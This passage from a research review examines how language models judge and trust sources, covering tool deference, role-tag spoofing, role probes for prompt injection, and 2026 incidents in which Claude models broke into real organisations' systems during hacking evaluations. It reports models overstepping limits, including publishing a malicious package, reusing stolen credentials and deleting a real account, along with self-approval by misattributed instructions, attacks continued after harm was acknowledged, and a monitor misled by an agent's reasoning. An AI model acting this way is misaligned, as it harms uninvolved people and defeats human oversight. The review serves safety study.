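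A further experiment tested whether the models checked the last digit of a reported sum. Adding 10 to the true answer keeps its last digit, while adding 11 changes it, so a model could reject the second value without redoing the sum. The researchers could read this difference from the internal states of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, at least as clearly in Llama as in Gemma. Strengthening the corresponding pattern of activity raised Gemma's acceptance of the reported values from 37% to 53% but left Llama's unchanged, so Llama made no measurable use of the information.

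The models' explanations were also unreliable. Before answering, Llama called the reported value correct on 58 of 60 problems, regardless of which internal states the researchers had arranged to replace. After answering, it gave judgements that followed the answer it had just given. It called the value correct on 29 problems in ordinary runs and on none when the replacement had changed its answers.

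These experiments covered few models and sometimes very few problems. The main copying experiment used 108 problems on which the model's behaviour differed between reported values, and replacing the state at the answer position at any one layer reversed that behaviour on only 19% of them. When the team separated the part of the internal state that a model can put into words from the remainder, only the remainder controlled acceptance, but another standard way of dividing the state did not separate the two as cleanly. The evidence that reported values take effect late in the network is therefore stronger than the evidence that models cannot express what decides their answers.

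### Too much trust and too much resistance

A model can trust too much, giving up a right answer for a wrong claim, or resist too much, keeping a wrong answer when the claim is right. The rate at which it agrees with a tool doesn't show how often it makes either error. For example, in *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen models a tool that predicts a document's category from its links to other documents. A model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the tool 60% of the time, and one with 7 billion agreed 98% of the time. They call this blind deference, but agreeing with an accurate tool can be the right policy.

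In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) measured excessive trust in tools separately from excessive resistance to them. They asked five open models 542 factual questions, recorded the answers, and then supplied a tool result that they knew to be right or wrong. The four instruction-tuned models kept a correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases when the tool result was wrong. When their own answer was wrong and the tool result was right, they followed the tool in 86% to 93% of cases. Excessive trust was thus far more common than excessive resistance. The team also reviewed 120 responses that repeated a wrong tool result, and none mentioned any disagreement.

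The results are different for mathematical reasoning. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports an audit of more than 32,000 cases in which models combined written reasoning with tool calls. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a contradiction between the reasoning and a tool's output, and the model kept to its own reasoning in over half of these contradictions. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) also found that models could be biased towards either the tool or their own memory, depending on the conditions. The maths results may differ from those of MemToC because a model solving a maths problem has already written an argument for its answer, whereas the models in MemToC had only a memory to set against the tool.

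No fixed level of trust would suit every problem. Kawada and Kellis showed models a value that was one more than the correct answer. On problems that the models almost never solved alone, this wrong value raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it put them close to the answer. On problems that they usually solved, it cut their success rate from 76% to 22%. The reliability that a source must exceed to be worth consulting is

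(G − W) / (R − W),

where G is the model's success rate alone, R its rate after seeing a right value, and W its rate after seeing a wrong one. With G = 0.76, W = 0.22 and, say, R = 0.95, the source must be right at least 74% of the time. On the problems that the models could hardly solve, the threshold is below zero, so even a source that was always off by one would help.

In many settings, never consulting a source would still be a worse mistake than always consulting it. When a source was right 80% of the time and otherwise off by one, the nine models lost at most 9.5 percentage points of accuracy by always consulting it and 18 to 35 points by never consulting it, compared with consulting it only when it helped.

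### Instructions about what to rely on

Developers often tell a model to rely on the documents it retrieves. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how such instructions affected fifteen systems. They took questions that a system had answered correctly from memory, gave it a document with the answer changed, and counted how often it adopted the error. A strict instruction required the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while a soft one let it override them with what it knew.

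On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted error in about 20% of cases under the strict instruction and 8% under the soft one. The rates were 16% and 6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 50% and 41% for Search-R1, a smaller model trained to use search. Across three sets of questions, the strict instruction raised the average rate by 11 to 13.5 percentage points. On average, errors near the end of a document misled the systems most often.

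With unaltered documents, the strict instruction made almost no difference to average accuracy on the trivia questions. In a separate test of two smaller models, the instruction led them to adopt more planted errors but did not clearly help them correct answers they had got wrong from memory. These questions favour memory because the researchers chose ones the models already knew and then falsified the documents. An agent asked about tonight's migration has no useful memory of it, so a soft instruction would not give it a better source to use.

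General warnings have worked poorly. When Varlamov and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that its tool might be unreliable, the model kept 13 percentage points more of its correct answers. But it followed correct tool outputs slightly less often, and after an explicit tool failure it became 61 percentage points less likely to withhold an answer. Telling the model that it could withhold its answer and report the disagreement cut its use of correct tool outputs from 88% to 24%. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, which changed little and sometimes strengthened their preferences. Schuster and colleagues told models that repetition should not influence them, which reduced its effect but did not remove it.

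Training worked better in some cases. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept most of the original ranking of sources. Varlamov and colleagues trained four models to choose between memory and a tool. Llama and Gemma kept more of their correct answers and followed correct tools at least as often as before. Mistral, trained on the same examples, became less likely to follow tools in general.

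Instructions that name a specific criterion seem more dependable than warnings about bias. In another of Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-Nano chose among sellers on Amazon. It picked the cheapest offer 48% of the time with no guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price.

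## Whether models can tell where a statement came from

Language models tend to give a number more weight when it comes from a tool than when it comes from a user. That habit is useful only if the model has the source right. Source tracking involves three abilities, and a model can have one without the others:

- naming the source of a statement when somebody asks;
- representing the source internally, so that the model's computation differs according to who sent the text;
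- letting the source govern how far the model relies on the statement.

GPT-4o, for example, could usually identify a claim's single weak origin but still presented the claim as established, so it had the first ability without the third. The evidence on the first two abilities is uneven because they are tested differently. Anyone can ask a model who sent a message, so some of those tests cover commercial frontier models. Measuring internal states requires the model's weights, so that work covers only open models, many of them small.

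### Asking who sent a message

Role tags give a model a simple and reliable way to identify a sender, because nothing that a user or web page writes can become a special token. The model only has to find the last special token that opened a message and read the role after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a two-layer network can do this.

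Researchers have tested whether real models can tell where a statement came from. They put a conversation into a model's context, picked a snippet that occurred only once, and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. In one version, the content read like text from a different sender. In the other, the content gave no hint of its sender, but ordinary text in the message imitated the tags that mark who sent it.

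Different cues misled different models. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever misled by content, but it was misled by imitation tags. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, failed completely on both. Edelman and colleagues attribute these errors to training. In ordinary conversations, text in user tags also reads like a user's text, so a model that judges by content gets the same answers as one that reads the tags correctly. The training data therefore doesn't favour reading the tags, which is more reliable.

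The same confusion affects what models do. In a set of simulated office tasks, text inside a tool result was made to look like a user's request. Every model tested carried out the false request more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. These were deliberate attacks, and the attacker could insert any characters, which many real tools prevent. On another benchmark, the team tested two restrictions on the attacker, and Claude Opus 5 resisted under only one of them. The results show that frontier models lack a dependable way of identifying senders, but not how often they mistake the sender of an ordinary message.

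Asking a model who sent a passage is also an imperfect way to find out what it is acting on. In two open models, the answers closely matched the behaviour: the models named the wrong sender for the passages that had fooled them and the right sender for the others. But an attacker who expected the question could change the answer while the attack still worked. Under such an attack, Gemma 4 31B named the wrong sender for almost none of the passages that had fooled it.

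### Role probes

Ye and colleagues developed a way to measure a model's internal view of the sender without asking it. They call the instrument a role probe, and build it in four steps:

1. Take 1,250 passages of web text that don't belong to any role in a conversation.
2. Make five copies of each passage and wrap them in the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its hidden state at each token, which is the list of numbers that a layer in the middle of the network produces.
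4. Train a linear classifier, which takes weighted sums of those numbers and turns them into probabilities, to predict which tags surround the token.

The copies differ only in their tags, so the classifier can learn only how the tags affect the hidden state. For any new token, it gives a probability for each role. The user score, for example, measures how closely the token's hidden state resembles the state that user tags produce.

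Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. The reasoning still scored 83% when the team removed every tag. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. Text that sounded like reasoning had the same internal effect as reasoning tags, and it overrode the user tags.

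A larger test used 200 real conversations and four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. It measured the user score of text written in a user's style, first inside user tags and then inside tool tags. If the models identified the sender by the tags alone, the user score inside tool tags would be close to zero.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
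|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The system score also falls steadily the further a token is from the start of the context, and inserting more system tags doesn't restore it. This may be why models give less priority to longer system prompts.

A sub-agent's report has the same kind of mismatch, because a model wrote it but it arrives in tool tags. An orchestrator that reads "Migration complete" in such a report may therefore represent it partly as its own statement. This is a guess based on Ye and colleagues' results, since they did not test such reports.

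Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell also have no probe results for closed frontier models, only evidence from behaviour. Their longer write-up, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), reports that these models now mostly resist an attack on their reasoning that worked in late 2025. The researchers think the models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, the models still judge where reasoning came from by its style, but more strictly.

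### Whether the probes measure a cause

Ye and colleagues claim that role confusion causes attacks to succeed. Their main evidence comes from 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent through a web page, in which they kept the malicious command the same and varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command had the lowest user scores and 70% of the time when it had the highest. The probe measured these scores before the model wrote anything, so its response can't have affected them.

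Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card but questioned the causal claim. The probe might predict successful attacks by measuring something that accompanies them without contributing to them.

To test whether the probe's direction affects whether attacks succeed, Mogford changed the model's internal states on 16 harmful requests. Pushing the states along that direction changed the probe's scores but not the success rate. This doesn't rule out a causal role, because pushing along a second direction, computed from the difference between successful and failed attacks, barely changed the success rate, although it should have if the method worked. Mogford then replaced the internal states of successful attacks with those of failed ones. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but random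 changes of the same size reduced it just as much, so this test was also inconclusive.

Two of Mogford's other observations weigh somewhat against the causal claim. About 95% of the internal difference between the effective and ineffective versions of an attack lay outside the directions the probe reads. Among attacks written in the same style, the probe's score no longer predicted which would succeed.

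In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that the probe's direction is a measurement and not the cause, and added that the team's own attempts at steering had not held up. The causal argument rests instead on the hijacking experiment, in which the command stayed the same while the surrounding text changed. Any hidden factor behind the results would have to follow the real tags, respond to a false claim about the sender, and affect obedience. The author argued that such a factor would be role identity, or part of it. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the surrounding text affects obedience only through the perceived role, when it could also make a command seem more urgent or official. The author conceded that the argument is weaker for the experiments that changed an attack's writing style, because restyling changes many things at once.

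In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals of attack on two newer open models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts for each. They scored each signal by the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless text, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal and model | All attacks | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
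|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe, Gemma-4-26B | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention measure, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention measure, Gemma-4-26B | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The role probe gave higher readings for successful attacks on both models, as the theory predicts, but the difference was small on Gemma. Measuring how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's task to the outside text identified successful attacks better than the probe did. Gupta and Tembey adapted the probe to measure resemblance to system text, whereas the original hijacking experiment measured resemblance to user text, so this is not a direct replication.

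Some of the weakness may also arise because Ye and colleagues trained the original probes on single messages. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole artificial conversations made of random tokens, and these probes separated clean tool results almost perfectly from those containing text that had fooled the model. This doesn't settle whether the state the probes detect causes the model to obey such text.

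### Marking text as the model's own

The causal evidence is better on the narrower question of whether a model can distinguish its own messages from other people's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text into an assistant message, a user message or a system message, and compared the model's internal states. Only the tags differed, so the model could not use writing style to identify the source.

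In 13 of 25 open models, the internal states for the assistant message were clearly distinct from those for the other two. Seven of the 13 could also identify the message as their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. None of the other 12 models could recognise their own messages, even when they reasoned first. If distinct internal states and recognition were unrelated, the probability of this pattern would be 0.004.

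The team then edited the mark. At each layer, they replaced a small part of the internal state of an assistant message with the values from the same text in a user message. In all seven set-ups, the rate at which the model claimed the message as its own fell to 0.07 or less. The opposite edit led models to claim the user's messages as their own, though the size of the effect varied widely. Random edits of the same kind had much less effect. The models could still repeat the last number in the message and do multiplication, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

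These results can be reconciled with those from role probes, even though gpt-oss-20b was in both studies and could recognise its own messages after reasoning. Li and colleagues kept the style constant, so the tags were the only cue, whereas Ye and colleagues made the style conflict with the tags. A model can detect the tags and still give more weight to style in such cases.

More capable models also don't seem to be automatically better at recognising their own messages. How far a model got on these tests was unrelated to its score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and only moderately related to its total size.

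### Remembering the source after a delay

An agent often has to identify a source many steps after the text arrived. Ranjan and colleagues tested this in their reality-monitoring study. In some trials the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In others it received one word and made up the second. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had made it up. The study used six models: four versions of Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. All are open, and none is at the frontier today.

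When asked immediately, every model identified its own words 100% of the time. This was partly because the models tended to answer "my own", and in one version of the test Gemma 3 12B recognised only 48% of the supplied words.

In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Accuracy was now 48% for their own words and 66% for supplied words, compared with 50% for guessing. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 38% and 76%. Most models therefore answered "supplied" most of the time and could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. Only Llama 3.3 could do so fairly well.

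Telling the models whether each answer was right brought the averages to about 57% for both kinds of word. But it made Gemma 3 12B systematically give the wrong source, as if it had swapped the two labels. After the delay, the models' confidence didn't predict whether an answer was correct.

The size of the drop is uncertain because Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default setting. The earliest pairs may no longer have been in the context window during the test, in which case the model would have had to guess. The direction of the error still matters for agents, because a model that mistakes its own words for supplied ones could later treat its own guess as a fact from the user.

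### Claude Code and its own instructions

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), by the programmer Gareth Dwyer, describes two similar cases from that year in a frontier product. In the first, Dwyer asked Claude to preview an unfinished article and list the five worst errors. Claude found five, wrote that they were all intentional and that it should deploy the article, and then published it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied that Dwyer had given the instruction. In the second, Claude asked whether to repeat a search for cheap flights, then answered its own question in Dwyer's voice and stopped.

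A follow-up post, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), collected cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to shut down a rented machine and then attributed it to the user. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took the question as approval.

Dwyer blamed the harness, suggesting that it had labelled Claude's internal messages as the user's. That would explain why Claude was so sure about who had written them, since it would have been correctly reading tags that were wrong. After publishing the post, Dwyer added that several readers doubted this because people had seen similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The mistakes also seemed more common when the context window was nearly full.

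Ye and colleagues count these cases as role confusion. On their account, Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as one because of how it sounds. In the exact text that the harness sent to the model, the false instruction would be inside user tags if the harness was at fault and inside assistant tags if the model was. Screenshots of the conversation can't show which. Both explanations could be right, in different cases.

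Either way, an agent that mistakes its own text for the user's can approve its own actions, because it uses the user's messages to decide what it has permission to do.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and deny having written their own text. Ye and colleagues note that many models, when writing an answer, say they did not reason beforehand, although the reasoning is in the context and affects the answer. They name DeepSeek v4 and some Claude models as exceptions that can quote their own reasoning.

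### Separating a belief from a fact

An agent that knows who made a statement still has to distinguish the statement from the facts. Suppose the user writes, "I believe all twelve tables were copied. Do I believe that?" The answer is yes, even if a query shows that only eleven were copied.

Suzgun and colleagues' *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced a benchmark called KaBLE to test this. Its 13 tasks include checking a fact, confirming what the user believes, confirming what a character called Mary or James believes, and working out what one person knows about another's knowledge. Each task has a version with true statements and one with false statements. Models often failed to acknowledge that the user held a belief when the belief was false.

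A model that answers "no" may have lost track of whose belief it is, or it may have taken the question as a request to check the fact. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines the second possibility. KaBLE expressed every belief with the verb "believe", whereas this study uses 18 verbs and compares instructions that require, allow or forbid fact-checking. It concludes that success depends on the phrasing. Some of the failures on KaBLE may therefore come more from a habit of correcting people than from an inability to separate belief from fact. KaBLE's original results also come from models available in 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's frontier models.

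### Whether an answer came from the context or from memory

Some statements in a context come from the model's own training. When an agent answers a question after reading a document, the answer may come from the document or from what the model already knew. If the two agree, nobody can tell from the answer which one the model used. To address this problem, *The Attribution Blind Spot* (May 2026) proposed comparing the model's internal states with and without the document.

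Yu, Xing and colleagues, in an October paper also called *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), tested how well signals of this kind predict or change which source a model uses, in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave the models passages that conflicted with their memory, such as one naming Rome when the model would otherwise answer Paris, so that the answer showed which source the model had used. They measured how far the model's internal state moved when a conflicting passage replaced one that agreed with its memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, the size of this movement predicted which source the model would use with a score of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.98 on another, on the same scale that Gupta and Tembey used.

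However, pushing the internal state in a way that changed only the size of the movement flipped none of 110 answers, while an equally strong push in a direction that predicted the answers less well flipped 24. Mogford's thermometer problem is thus a general one, since a signal can accurately measure what a model will do without being a way to control it. Yu and colleagues also state that their method can't recover the source of an answer when the document and the model's memory agree. The two normally agree when an agent reads an accurate document.

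An agent's developers could instead ask the model which source it used. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what models base such answers on. They gave four open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the context or from its own knowledge.

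The researchers edited the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for every token processed, after the model had answered but before they asked about the answer's source. Removing the document from the cache or replacing it with a different one never changed what the model reported as the answer's source, even though the model could quote the replacement. They then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run to the other. In every case, all four models then reported the source from the run that the results came from.

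The models' reports therefore depended on a trace left over from producing the answer, not on rereading the document to see whether it supported the answer. The trace may record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it, and the experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. The experiments also don't show how accurate such reports are in general, because the researchers kept only the runs in which the model's first report was the expected one.

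If larger models work the same way, compaction would remove the basis for these reports. A summary might preserve the answer "Paris", but the model would process the summary as new text, and the stored results from the original question and answer would be gone.

### An agent that misexplained its own summary

*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a related failure that Waites came across while testing compaction software. Waites set the software to compact the context after a single message, with a second model writing the summary, and then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction.

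The agent said no, and correctly explained what compaction is. It said yes when asked whether its context contained a summary, and described the contents accurately. When asked how the summary got there, it said the system had provided it as a briefing at the start of the conversation. It repeated this when Waites pressed it.

The agent could read the summary but had no way to work out where it came from. As Waites points out, it would have needed to remember a time before the summary existed, and compaction had erased that memory. By mistaking the summary for a briefing from the system, the agent also attributed it to a more reliable source. Such a briefing sounds like something the developers wrote and checked, but another model had produced the summary moments earlier by condensing the conversation.

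Waites then had the software add a line to the context giving the number of compactions so far. With the same model and instructions, the agent now answered correctly that there had been one. This is a single informal test, and Waites doesn't name the model. It also doesn't show that the agent had got better at recognising a summary, because the added line contained the answer.

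## How an accepted conclusion changes the reading of later observations

An agent that accepts a false statement can still recover if it reads later evidence correctly, but it risks interpreting that evidence as if the statement were true.

Suppose the orchestrator has accepted "Migration complete" and gives it a probability of 0.88. Three more observations arrive: the copy took less time than usual, the new database is smaller than the old one, and a sales report comes out short. If the observations are independent and each is three times as likely when a table is missing, an orchestrator that updated after each one would go from 0.88 to 0.71, then 0.45, then 0.21. But each observation also has an innocent explanation, such as a quiet server or better compression. An orchestrator that accepts the innocent explanation every time because it believes the migration is complete would still be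 at 0.88 after thirty such observations.

An agent may use background knowledge to interpret an observation, but it is a mistake to use the conclusion that the observation is supposed to test. The agent would then count its prior belief in that conclusion again with every new observation.

### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of information (the flag) from a target machine. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the exercises had noticed. The models started from a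 false premise, which came from a source they had good reason to trust, and worked for 10 to 34 hours while tool results contradicted it.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model generally called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

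Anthropic's researchers showed each tool output from this run, without the rest of the context, to separate instances of Mythos 5. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly described the output as real for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address the question for 27%.

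In one of the three cases, the model came to believe the internet was simulated and treated observations that should have counted against this premise as evidence for it. It noticed that PyPI's registration page had protection against bots and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account of the incidents, the model based this on not recognising the authorities behind the websites' security certificates and on the systems' calendars showing 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model took them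 for scripted actors.

The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of roughly 1,880, and was near zero when the package went online. It jumped to about 40% after the second of two compactions, perhaps because the summary dropped some of the text that had sustained the conclusion, but it did not jump after the first.

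### Realism cues and flat statements

To find out what would have stopped the model, Anthropic's researchers edited what it had just seen at chosen points in the run and restarted it many times from those points. At the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, they added signs of a real network, such as genuine certificate details. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from 11%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of restarts with or without the signs. In one restart it wrote that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

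At the top of a tool result, the researchers then added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading it, the model never continued on its original route, but in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

The line probably worked because it ruled out the model's explanation. An elaborate enough simulation would also have convincing certificates, so a model that already assumes such a simulation can accept any number of realistic details without revising that assumption. It can't do the same with a sentence that denies the simulation outright. But that sentence, which worked where a long run of raw output had not, was only an assertion in a tool result. An assertion in the prompt had also set the model's course at the start, and a false line in the tool result might have been just as persuasive as the true one.

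Even explicit instructions lost their effect quickly. A user message limiting the exercise to the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, 55% of the time when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and 40% when three turns did. A developer who relies on such a reminder should repeat it right before any step that could do damage.

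Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even when it expressed doubt. In one case, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. Even a 1% chance would have justified a check, given the stakes. Across all the cases in which it had admitted some chance of harm, it responded to this question by going back to claiming certainty 56% of the time, and by stopping or limiting its actions 7% of the time.

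### Opus 4.7 and an inferred permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In an exercise about a fictional company, it attacked the intended target for a long time without success, then found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised that the website and its users were real, but inferred that the company must be part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.

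Neither fact establishes permission, because a company can share a name with a fictional one by chance, and a network connection shows only that nobody blocked it. Yet when researchers asked the model during the attack whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. When they restarted the model from key moments without asking about permission, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

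Because Opus 4.7 had accepted a conclusion about permission, only evidence about permission affected its behavior. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model interacted with the site (67%, compared with 69% before). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading, not making changes. A note from the user prohibiting access cut it to zero. A test that added only signs that the situation was real would have wrongly suggested that evidence had no effect on this model. Testers therefore need to identify the conclusion an agent is acting on before they test whether new evidence can change it.

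### Why the evidence did not change the actions

Trust in the operator explains part of the gap between 79% and 1%. During the run, the model had read a prompt that ruled out internet access, and the separate instances had not. Operators also fill these exercises with realistic detail, so one realistic output is weak evidence of real internet access. If the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output was 1.5 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, twelve independent outputs would make the real internet more likely. The model saw far more than twelve, but they were not independent, since a good simulation would make all of them look real. The two percentages also measure somewhat different things, because the separate instances had to answer a question that the model could ignore during its run.

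What the operator said does not explain why Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real and then acted as before. It also does not easily explain a separate incident at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which ran one exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 still described the people it was targeting as simulated.

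Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the worst of these runs, in which the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. They resumed the task in a simulated environment from a summary of the run, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

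Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three of the six showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. This pattern is similar to that of the models that rejected bad solutions as checkers but adopted them as solvers. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

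Their report also describes how Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is about equally likely whether the maintainer is a human or an AI agent. The team identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning alone should have produced some errors in the other direction.

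This one-sidedness most likely comes from pressure to finish the task. The best evidence is the third of Anthropic's incidents, which involved an unreleased research model. When its target machine shut down, the model used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. In its reasoning, the model classed 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate instance classed 66% that way. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because the model was considering the question at the time. Anthropic's researchers then changed the instructions so that the model could end an impossible task without penalty. When they restarted it from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they instead showed it only unambiguous evidence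 of a real network, it left the real targets alone but always looked for simulated ones.

A further experiment on the same model isolated the effect of an accepted conclusion. The researchers restarted the original run from a late point, where the model had recognised a real company's name and stopped, and wrote the first words of its reasoning for it. The model stopped within ten turns every time when those words stated that the target was real, and never did when they stated that the internet was simulated. The evidence in the context was the same in both conditions, so the opening statement determined how the model used it.

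Training may have taught the models to conclude that they were in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" when in doubt has usually been right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning, correctly, that a website was fake. Anthropic had also left out some training tasks that reward accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible. A version trained with a broader set of such material scored a median of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model. However, Anthropic has found no single root cause.

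Newer models did better in simulated exercises based on the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The exercises therefore can't show what either model would do on a real network it mistook for a simulated one.

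### The withdrawn account

In its first account, published on 30 July, Anthropic took the models' stated beliefs as their actual beliefs. It said that Claude had thought the real systems were part of the exercise, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic withdrew this interpretation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

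A model's written reasoning is only a claim about what it believed or why it acted. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted UK AISI researchers who were not yet sure when the agent in their own incident understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

The July account also noted with some optimism that the research model, the newest of the three it covered, had stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers restarted the model from that point without adding to its reasoning, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

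An automated monitor made the same mistake as the July account. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results. It had accepted the repeated statement that everything was simulated. A reviewer should therefore judge the actions and outputs before reading the agent's explanation of them.

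Mythos 5's actual beliefs remain unclear. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words produced descriptions suggesting a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because these tools can produce false descriptions.

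The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one outside partner built all four evaluations, and describes the incidents as a supply-chain problem instead of four separate model failures. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them. But the open connection explains how the models reached real systems, not how they interpreted the evidence once there.

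METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks and can be extended. It had published no findings on them by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different document and is based on that document alone.

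### Unsupported links between true statements

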